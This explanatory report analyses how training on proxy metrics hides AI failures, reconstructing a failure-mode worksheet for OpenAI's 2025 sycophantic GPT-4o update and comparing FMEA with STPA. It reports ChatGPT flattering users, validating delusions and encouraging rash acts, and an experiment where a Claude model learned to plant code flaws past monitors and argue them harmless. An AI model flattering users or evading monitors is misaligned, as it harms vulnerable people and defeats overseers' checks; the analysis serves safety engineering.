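Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, makes a more general argument against training away visible problems. In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback hides problems in the same way. It fixes some problems but also selects for behaviour that raters systematically overlook. Engineers usually improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that, and they can't do this if they can't see the problems.

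One commenter objects that the argument treats repeated design as either working or failing. The commenter says training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it might do enough good to prevent a disaster. Wentworth answers that companies will fix the visible problems anyway for commercial reasons, and that further research on this kind of training would rarely change the outcome. That answer is about how researchers should spend their time, so it gives a product team no reason to leave known flattery in place.

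Another commenter notes that organisations that hide their problems tend to lose customers, elections or staff. These losses limit the damage, but slowly, and they do little for people who are harmed but aren't customers. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether careful iteration could make an already fairly obedient AI fully open to correction. It warns that trying this with superintelligence would probably fail.

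*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) accepts that training can hide problems but argues that all alignment training relies on some proxy. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a Claude model to plant flaws in code without alerting monitors. The model used its written reasoning to devise subtler flaws when the monitor checked only the finished code, and to argue that the flaws were harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When researchers trained it against both monitors together, reasoning no longer helped it plant more flaws undetected. The essay also suggests alternatives to a penalty, such as closing the loophole in the task or leaving flagged answers out of the training data.

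Wentworth's warning applies most strongly when a team trains on the same signal it uses to detect problems. A team that trains on the flattery filter and also reports the filter's results as evidence of success is in the executive's position. It can avoid this by judging the assistant on the comparison between the user's plan and the rival's.

### Controls that fail together

Teams often combine controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit depends heavily on whether the controls fail independently. If ten controls each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail in one case in ten, as often as a single control would.

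Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest are training on human feedback, training on another model's feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
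- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

The overlap makes sense because all three techniques follow the standard training pipeline and rely on someone or something to judge answers. A team that adds model feedback to human feedback may gain less protection than it expects.

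Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. One pairs debate, in which two models argue before a judge, with representation engineering, in which developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think this pair would cover most of the conditions, although in their table both techniques are vulnerable to the last one. They call the analysis highly exploratory, and it rests on their judgement. Two techniques with the same weakness also needn't fail on the same occasion.

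#### Two controls for flattery

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a shared weakness affects two controls. Suppose the flattery filter misses 5 per cent of open and 90 per cent of hidden flattery, as in the earlier example. Staff reviewers miss 10 per cent of open and 60 per cent of hidden flattery. At first, one flattering answer in ten is hidden.

Overall, the filter misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5 per cent of flattering answers, and the reviewers miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15 per cent. If the two failed independently, both would miss

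13.5% × 15% ≈ 2.0%.

But hidden flattery is difficult for both. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of flattery, both miss

0.9 × 5% × 10% + 0.1 × 90% × 60% ≈ 5.9%.

If their errors overlapped as much as possible, both would miss every answer that the more reliable one missed. That is 5 per cent of open flattery and 60 per cent of hidden flattery, or 10.5 per cent overall.

| Situation | Flattering answers that both controls miss |
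|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2.0% |
| Shared difficulty with hidden flattery | 5.9% |
| As much overlap as the miss rates allow | 10.5% |
| Shared difficulty, after training makes nine in ten flattering answers hidden | 49% |

In the last row, training against the filter has produced more of the answers that both controls handle badly, though the controls themselves have not got worse. A team that measured the two miss rates before training and multiplied them would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than twenty.

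To check for this, the team can plant known examples of both kinds of flattery and count how often both controls miss the same example. The team should repeat the check after training.

### Owners, deadlines and reopening the analysis

Each control needs one named owner who has the authority to delay a launch and isn't responsible for the main metric. The deadline should reflect how fast the harm grows. "Next quarter" is too late for a recommender that retrains every night. The worksheet should also record what happens if the team misses the deadline, such as a return to the previous version.

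Measures kept out of training need particular care because they can leak into it by accident. A model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) is one such measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in an issue brief that developers generally avoid training this reasoning to "look nice", so that it remains useful as a check.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. Redwood argues that an earlier error affecting Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to rework its process. An owner could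 require an automatic check, before each training run, that no reserved measure feeds into the reward.

A yearly review would miss most of the changes that matter. The team should reopen the affected rows when any of these happens:

- A new model replaces the old one, or the same model trains for longer.
- Developers change the reward, a filter or the weight of any measure.
- The product reaches a new group of users, such as children or speakers of another language.
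- An agent gains a tool or a permission.
- Managers introduce a new target, bonus or launch rule.
- A measure kept in reserve enters training, even by mistake.
- An incident or complaint doesn't fit any existing row.
- The main metric rises much faster than anyone predicted.

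## A worked analysis: a chat assistant tuned on user approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a good case for working through the whole procedure. It made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. The company published two accounts of what had gone wrong, with enough detail to fill in most of a worksheet. The worksheet below is a reconstruction, not OpenAI's own, and all its scores are invented for illustration.

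### What changed, and what the tests showed

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

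Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained more briefly that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

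Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the new version:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| User experiment | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | The users liked it |
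| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

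OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said that releasing it was a mistake. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Scope and metric

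This analysis covers the product, the step that builds the reward, and the decision to launch. An analyst who looked only at the model would have had little to examine besides the offline test results, which were good.

The team should include someone who works on the assistant's tone and someone who reads users' messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and a worksheet team should have seen those emails.

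The metric form needs two columns, because OpenAI used approval once to train the model and again to choose between versions.

| Line | Thumbs signal in training | User experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | Ratings of ChatGPT's replies, with a weight that OpenAI didn't disclose | Thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, including daily return |
| Intended outcome | The reply helped | The new version is more useful |
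| Links | The reply helps → the user notices → thumbs-up | The version is useful → users prefer it → they come back |
| Optimiser | The training program | The team choosing from a handful of candidates |
| How hard and how fast | Throughout reinforcement learning | Five major updates in about a year |
| Period | Usually soon after the reply | The length of the experiment |

The weakest link in the first column is "the user notices". Someone who asks about a business plan can tell immediately whether the answer is pleasant, but may need a year to find out whether it was right.

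Two changes can pass separate tests and still cause trouble together. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 points on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6, while users' approval is 5 for the honest reply and 9 for the flattering one. A new signal adds 0.4 times the approval to each score, which leaves the honest reply ahead, 10 to 9.6. Better memory raises approval of the flattering reply to 11, because the assistant now knows what this user likes to hear. Without the new signal, this has no effect on the scores, and the honest reply stays ahead, 8 to 6. With both changes, the flattering reply wins, 10.4 to 10.

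| Changes made | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Memory only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| New signal only | 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 10.0 | 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 |
| Both | 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 10.0 | 6 + 0.4 × 11 = 10.4 |

The flattering reply wins only when OpenAI makes both changes. The numbers are invented, so they show only that OpenAI's explanation is possible.

### The worksheet

The analyst can find the first rows by asking what would earn approval without helping the user. The answers are flattery, agreement with false beliefs and encouragement of rash acts. Asking what would bring users back without helping them adds dependence. The last two rows come from asking who supplies the ratings and who uses them.

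| Row | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Control at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The assistant praises weak work and bad plans | Praise wins approval whether or not the user deserves it | People spend time and money on bad ideas | Expert testers |
| False beliefs | It agrees with mistaken or delusional beliefs | Users may mark down a reply that contradicts them | The belief hardens, in the worst case into a mental-health crisis | Safety tests on high-stakes topics |
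| Rash acts | It encourages angry or impulsive users to act | Support feels good before the consequences arrive | Broken relationships, injury or death | The same safety tests |
| Dependence | It prolongs conversations and acts as a close friend | The launch decision takes account of daily return | Loneliness and less contact with other people | None; research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process |
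| Habit | Users get used to flattery and mark down other styles | The ratings come from people who already use the assistant | More honest versions look worse, so flattery persists | None |
| Launch choice | The team releases the most flattering candidate | The user experiment rewards the same approval as training | Everyone gets the flattering version within days | Expert testers, whom managers can overrule |

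Flattery is the mildest of these failures and the easiest to spot. After the release, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

A causal diagram helps most with the dependence row. If training credits each reply only with its own rating, the path reply → attachment → later ratings doesn't affect the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to create attachment. But the launch decision does depend on attachment, through the longer path candidate version → attachment → daily return → launch. Removing the thumbs signal would therefore leave the cause of dependence in place, because the product team would still tend to choose the version whose users are so attached that they return every day.

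### The habit row over time

The habit row is the least obvious of the six. It describes a feedback loop that could run for years. Users rate flattering replies highly and get used to them. When a less flattering version arrives, they rate it lower or use it less, which gives the company a reason to bring the old style back. The next round of training then uses ratings from people with a stronger taste for flattery.

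Suppose users prefer a warmth of 4 on a ten-point scale. Each update makes the assistant one point warmer than they currently prefer, because a little extra warmth wins approval, and their taste then moves halfway towards the new level. After five updates, users prefer 6.5 and the assistant is at 7. Each new version was only one point warmer than users preferred at the time, so no single experiment would have shown the shift.

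| When | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Users prefer the flattering version | OpenAI's user experiment |
| Weeks or months | Users get used to the style | Plausible, but needs a test |
| Next version | Some users reject a less flattering assistant | Complaints about GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| After the complaints | The company offers a friendlier style again | OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 |

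The last two entries rely on Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that some users found GPT-5, the next default model, colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had mitigated the serious mental-health issues, and users could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid".

This fits the loop but doesn't establish it. The people who complained may have liked warmth before they ever used ChatGPT, or disliked GPT-5 for other reasons. A team could separate these explanations by randomly giving new users a warm or a neutral assistant for a month, then asking both groups to rate the same unfamiliar replies. If the group with the warm assistant rates flattery higher, getting used to warmth has increased their liking for flattery. Comparing old and new users wouldn't show this, because people who dislike flattery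 may already have left.

### What to test before release

OpenAI tested its changes separately and then combined them, so it could have missed an interaction like the one in the calculation. Training all eight combinations of three changes would be expensive. A cheaper plan takes four runs: one with every change, and three that each leave out a different one. If sycophancy appears in the full version but not in the one without the thumbs signal, that signal was needed to produce it.

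The team also needs a direct measure of flattery. The comparison between a user's own plan and a rival's is one such measure, but an assistant that praised both equally would pass it. The team should therefore add plans with known flaws and count how many of those flaws the assistant mentions. For the false-beliefs and rash-acts rows, the team needs simulated users in distress, because earlier experiments showed that training on user feedback can teach a model to single out the few people who reward harmful replies.

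Such tests were already feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### Scoring the rows

The ratings below use the information available before the release. They assume the planned training and the controls OpenAI had in place. Severity is rated for one affected person.

| Row | S | O | D | RPN | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
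| Flattery | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 | Usually recoverable; directly rewarded; testers may notice |
| False beliefs | 9 | 5 | 9 | 405 | Can worsen delusions; few users affected; average ratings hide them |
| Rash acts | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 | Can kill; rarer; safety tests cover only part of it |
| Dependence | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 | Slow to reverse; rewarded through daily return; looks like success |
| Habit | 5 | 5 | 9 | 225 | Keeps other failures going; plausible but untested; no measure |
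| Launch choice | 10 | 6 | 8 | 480 | Can let the rash-acts row through; users like flattery; testers can be overruled |

The order of the rows means little, even apart from the known faults of the RPN. If each rating could be off by one point, the top row could score as low as 315 and the bottom row as high as 360. The last row also combines the severity of its worst effect with the frequency of a much milder one, since most people who got the flattering version would have come to no serious harm.

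The detection column is more useful. Every row scores at least 7, and three rows have a severity of 9 or 10, so the release could kill or seriously harm someone and the team would have no reliable way of finding out. A competent team could have reached that conclusion without knowing how the release would turn out.

Later events suggest that the flattery score was too pessimistic and the false-beliefs score was about right. Users spotted the open flattery within two days, so the public backlash revealed the mildest failure first. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't see the scale of the disturbing conversations, because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and not yet for psychological distress.

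### What rests on hindsight

| Row | Could have been written before release | Rests on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The whole row: OpenAI had discussed the risk and the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy | That the combined changes weakened the main reward signal |
| False beliefs | The failure mode and cause, with the March emails as a warning | Reporters' count of nearly 50 mental-health crises during ChatGPT conversations |
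| Rash acts | The whole row, from earlier experiments with thumbs ratings | OpenAI's finding that this update urged impulsive actions |
| Dependence | The failure mode: OpenAI began studying attachment with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024 | How many people sought deeply personal advice |
| Habit | The failure mode, as a guess | All the evidence for its later stages |
| Launch choice | The whole row | That the candidate users liked best really was too flattering |

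OpenAI says that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year earlier and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. But Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Krueger had tested an earlier OpenAI model in 2020, after people became attached to companions on Replika, an app that used the company's technology.

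The count of nearly 50 crises, in which nine people went to hospital and three died, covers ChatGPT conversations in general. Some of those conversations took place with versions other than the April update, so the count doesn't measure that update's effect.

### Choosing controls

OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with bad business advice, because people have time to find out it was bad. But it could make dependence worse, since someone who has come to rely on the assistant may report great satisfaction for months. Each of the other controls also needs checking for what it would reward.

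| Control | Rows it addresses | What it could reward |
|---|---|---|
| Give thumbs ratings less weight | Flattery, false beliefs, rash acts | Little that is new, but the team loses a signal that often reveals real errors |
| Ask users about advice weeks later | Flattery, rash acts | Attachment to the assistant |
| Require a sycophancy test for release | Flattery, false beliefs, launch choice | Hidden flattery, if anyone trains on the test |
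| Let expert testers veto a release | Launch choice | Appointing testers who seldom object |
| Try new versions on volunteers first | Launch choice | Pleasing enthusiasts, who may not include vulnerable users |
| Remove daily return from the launch decision | Dependence, launch choice | Whatever usage figure replaces it |

A team that can implement only two of these controls should choose the sycophancy test and the removal of daily return. The test would detect sycophancy that currently goes unnoticed, and removing daily return would eliminate a cause that no change to training would address.

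A slower release would also limit the damage. With 500 million weekly users, a release to 1 per cent still reaches about 5 million people, so the team would have to check for rare harm during that stage, not just whether the average user is happy.

### Would the analysis have changed the decision?

The testers had already raised their doubts, and OpenAI overruled them. The programmer Simon Willison thought this was the biggest mistake, and criticised the company for giving automated tests and user experiments more weight than its experts (Willison, 2025). An analysis could have helped by showing why those experiments deserved less weight.

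Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in five is seriously sycophantic. Sycophantic candidates win the user experiment 90 per cent of the time and sound ones 80 per cent, because users like both. After a win, the chance that the candidate is sycophantic is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%,

so the good result has told the team almost nothing about sycophancy. Now suppose that testers complain about 60 per cent of sycophantic candidates and 10 per cent of sound ones, independently of the experiment. After a win and a complaint, the chance is

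(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 63%.

A vague complaint can therefore be much stronger evidence than a large experiment that measures the wrong thing. A worksheet would have shown this, since its launch-choice row lists a win in the experiment as the expected result for a candidate that is too flattering.

Whether that would have stopped the release depends on whose account is right. If nobody had named sycophancy, as OpenAI says, the worksheet could have turned a feeling that something was off into a specific, testable question. If the tone team had already named it, as the Times reported, the company knew of the risk but had no rule requiring it to act, and it might have put the usage figures ahead of another document describing the risk too. The analysis would probably have made a difference only if managers had agreed beforehand not to launch a model that had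 failed a sycophancy test or hadn't been given one.

The threshold would matter as well, because a rule that the new version must be no worse than the old one would have allowed whatever flattery was already there. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI went back to was itself one of the updates Altman described as too "sycophant-y".

### Later models and release practice

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user experiments look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes try new versions on volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. These promises address the gaps in the worksheet well, but they don't show how managers would act the next time good usage figures conflict with a failed test.

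GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The child-safety organisation Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental-health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both results suggest more progress on the false-beliefs row than on dependence. They come from conversations about mental health, so they are weak evidence about flattery of ordinary work.

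After the launch, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users and heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 per cent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These people may be vulnerable, but the figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

According to four employees, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Under the rules for reopening an analysis, the team should have revisited the dependence and launch-choice rows in response to that target. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, described the company's aim as healthy engagement and said that users return to ChatGPT because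 it is useful. That may be true of most users, but people who are becoming dependent on ChatGPT also raise the number of daily active users.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) presents sycophancy as a deliberate design that keeps people talking, supplies the company with training data and draws users into more expensive subscriptions. It cites a former OpenAI safety researcher's analysis of the chat logs of a man who came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT agreed with him in 86 per cent of its communications and flattered him in 91 per cent. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The chat logs are one extreme case, and the ratio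 of "yes" to "no" is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable, and had it simulate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it more (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. The states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and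 lied to adults*, 2026).

The states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer-protection law. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, also quotes Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach as saying it would be foolish to wait for Congress.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are relevant to how most teenagers use the product, but they can't rule out serious harm to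 a small group of heavy users, who would barely change the figures.

The states still have to prove their allegations, and the hardest to prove may be that OpenAI intended the flattery. OpenAI has described it as a side effect of badly balanced rewards. A worksheet would list the same cause in either case, because training on approval rewards flattery whether or not anyone wanted it. But if OpenAI had completed a worksheet before April 2025, the dates would show which harms the company had foreseen, and the controls column would show what it had decided to do about them.

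## What failure-mode analysis misses, and hazard analysis as an alternative

The ChatGPT worksheet had rows for a launch decision and for users' changing tastes, but neither is a part that can break. Some safety engineers think such problems need a different method. The best-known candidate is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis in which the analyst looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between controllers, whether human or automated.

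### Random faults and systematic ones

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues against FMEA because engineers designed it for random hardware failures. Radiation occasionally knocks out a component, for example, and past records show how often. Software failures are systematic. If two parts of a program can wrongly change the same variable at the same time, every copy of the program has the flaw, and only a design change removes it. Such flaws are even harder to address in machine learning, because the designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

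Khlaaf also objects that FMEA concentrates on parts, so an analyst can miss harm that emerges when parts that each work correctly interact. She would reserve FMEA for hardware components, as part of an assessment of the whole system. She suspects that the term "software FMEA" has misled AI developers, since it usually refers to work on low-level industrial controllers and programmable chips.

The objection about randomness is only partly right. Car makers already use FMEA for systematic flaws. The low wax coating in ReliaSoft's sample was a mistake in the design of every door, and the remedy was to change the design. An analyst doing a process FMEA can also list what could go wrong without knowing failure rates. The occurrence score does depend on rates, but Khlaaf's framework has the same difficulty because it ranks hazards by probability and severity, and she leaves how to estimate probability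 for AI to later research. Her sample entry, on a skin-cancer classifier that works badly on darker skin, looks like a row from an FMEA, with a trigger, effects, mitigations, and risk ratings before and after mitigation.

Her point about interactions is stronger. The FMEA procedure doesn't make the analyst consider two rows of the worksheet together. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, for example, had each looked beneficial on its own. An analyst can add a row for a combination of changes, but has to think of the combination first. The governance level in AI-FMEA and the system-wide hazard analysis in the newer ML FMEA help with this, but both go beyond the classical worksheet.

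### Harm from a system that meets its intent

Khlaaf also argues that AI developers often treat safety as getting a system to do what people intend, while safety engineers also look for harm that the intended function itself causes. Safety engineers therefore have to assess even a system that meets its specification perfectly, which supports the study of metric-driven failures.

This goes further than the recommender's metric-driven row. Suppose the recommender shows people videos they are glad to have seen, and some users stay up until three in the morning watching them. The clicks and the intended outcome both look good, but these users lose sleep. Redefining the function made regretted videos count as an ordinary failure, but it doesn't help here, because the recommender performs the redefined function too. To count the lost sleep as a failure, the analyst would have to add "without making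 them lose sleep" to the function, and so would already need to know about the harm.

In slides from 2018, INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, draws a similar distinction between reliability and safety. It assigns cases where a system is unreliable but safe to FMEA, and cases where a system is reliable but unsafe to STPA. One of its examples is a spacecraft whose software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because it had wrongly registered a landing.

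### How STPA works

The standard guide is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*. The method has four steps:

1. Define the purpose. The analyst lists the losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Each hazard, reversed, gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
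2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as commands and rules, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each control action, the analyst considers the contexts in which it could create a hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might not work.

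A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Each has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates why this matters with a lander that crashes. The legs vibrate as they unfold, which sends the computer a false touchdown signal. Its process model now places the craft on the ground, so the computer correctly follows its rules and disables the thrusters. The loss is the crash, the unsafe control action is disabling the thrusters in mid-air, and the loss scenario is a wrong process model caused by false feedback.

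For the third step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities: a controller might fail to take an action, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for the wrong length of time. STPA doesn't include ratings for likelihood or detection. This avoids the problems of multiplying ranks, but the analyst needs another way to decide what to fix first.

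### A product team that sees only clicks

The following analysis of the recommender is invented for illustration. The loss is that users waste time on videos they regret and stop trusting the service. The hazard is a feed that contains many such videos. The control structure has three levels:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Set the product team's targets and budget | Clicks per quarter |
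| Product team | Choose the training reward; launch or withdraw a version | Clicks per day |
| Recommender | Choose which videos to show | Clicks on each video |

The analyst can see the problem before listing any failures. Everyone who could change the feed receives a version of the same number but no information about regret. Users' complaints go to support staff, who have no control over the recommender and don't report to the product team.

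The four possibilities then give these unsafe control actions for the product team:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The team leaves a version running although users regret much of what it shows |
| Taken when unsafe | The team launches a version that gains clicks through regretted videos |
| Wrong time or order | The team launches to everyone before asking trial users about regret |
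| Wrong duration | The team ends a trial after two weeks, although regret takes a month to appear |

Several loss scenarios could lead to the launch in the second row, and each needs a different remedy.

| Why the team launches the version | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| It believes that a click means a satisfied user | Compare clicks with a survey before each launch |
| Complaints about regret stop at the support desk | Support staff report them to the product team |
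| It knows about the regret, but its bonus depends on clicks | Someone without that bonus can block the launch |

Adding a survey, even a perfectly accurate one, isn't enough if the results arrive too late, as they could with a monthly survey. At the growth rate from the earlier calculation without boredom, regretted videos that start with 10 per cent of exposure reach 28 per cent after a week of nightly training and 96 per cent after 30 days.

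A safe action can also fail. The team might replace the harmful version with an older one, but nightly training on clicks could then recreate the problem.

The original FMEA row listed the way clicks are counted as the cause, which suggests changing the reward. The STPA shows why the team might never find out that the reward needs changing, and who would have to tell them.

### The two methods on an image generator

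The most direct comparison of the methods is by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*. They applied both to professional artists' use of text-to-image systems, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or released such systems. The lead researcher then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three scopes.

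| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. Both methods produced 47 entries in total, but the counts are a poor measure of which works better because the lists were deliberately incomplete. The STPA for the training data, for example, covered only four of the six control actions in the diagram.

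With both methods, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words. Because new words often come from marginalised groups, the system might not recognise words used by artists from those groups. Only the STPA revealed problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical risks might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team might also never see the results from the filter that checks finished images, so it would have no reason to correct the model's settings.

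These findings matter for success metrics because a team can't respond to harm it never hears about. But they don't prove that FMEA can't reveal such problems. The FMEA for the training data covered six filtering steps but left out the step of agreeing the requirements. An analyst who had included that step, with "delayed" as a prompt, would probably have found the late requirements too. The advantage of STPA is that the analyst has to include the teams in the diagram, which is easy to forget in an FMEA.

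The study has other limits. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the people who built the systems supplied information but didn't take part in the analysis. Nobody compared the predictions with later incidents. Rismani and colleagues also left out how companies evaluate such products, although they say it would be worth studying, so their results provide little direct evidence about metric-driven failures.

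### Adapting STPA to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) wrote PHASE, a guideline meant to make STPA usable by people without safety training. They based it on three cases: a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and the image generators. They found that STPA's steps needed few changes. The main change was a broader list of losses, which for the image generators included loss of creativity and diversity.

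An analyst drawing the arrows for the infection warning has to determine whether doctors may ignore it. If they may, the warning is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the system controls the doctors, and a false alarm leads directly to unnecessary tests. The software is identical in both cases, so testing the model alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

PHASE treats evaluation metrics as a form of feedback, which suits the recommender well. But arrows for control and feedback crudely represent people who influence each other or decide things together. An analyst also can't usefully draw such a diagram of the inside of a model, because the developers don't control what it learns. PHASE has had little testing; four graduate students tried an early draft.

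*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA for reinforcement learning, describes a simulated drone that had to fly past a tree. Without wind, the drone avoided the tree on every run, but it came closer than the minimum safe distance. A success rate would have hidden this violated constraint. In a medium wind, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, partly because the drone sometimes steered too little and sometimes too much.

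#### STPA at frontier AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to safeguards around an AI agent that helps with a company's research. In one loss scenario with no technical cause, staff detect a serious problem but delay shutting the agent down because competitors are close behind and managers want the work finished. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

Critics often say that STPA takes too much work. Mylius responds by citing a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and at least four major incidents probably would have been avoided if the analysis had been done earlier. This is encouraging, but the pilot wasn't about AI, and one of the two people who reported it was John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook.

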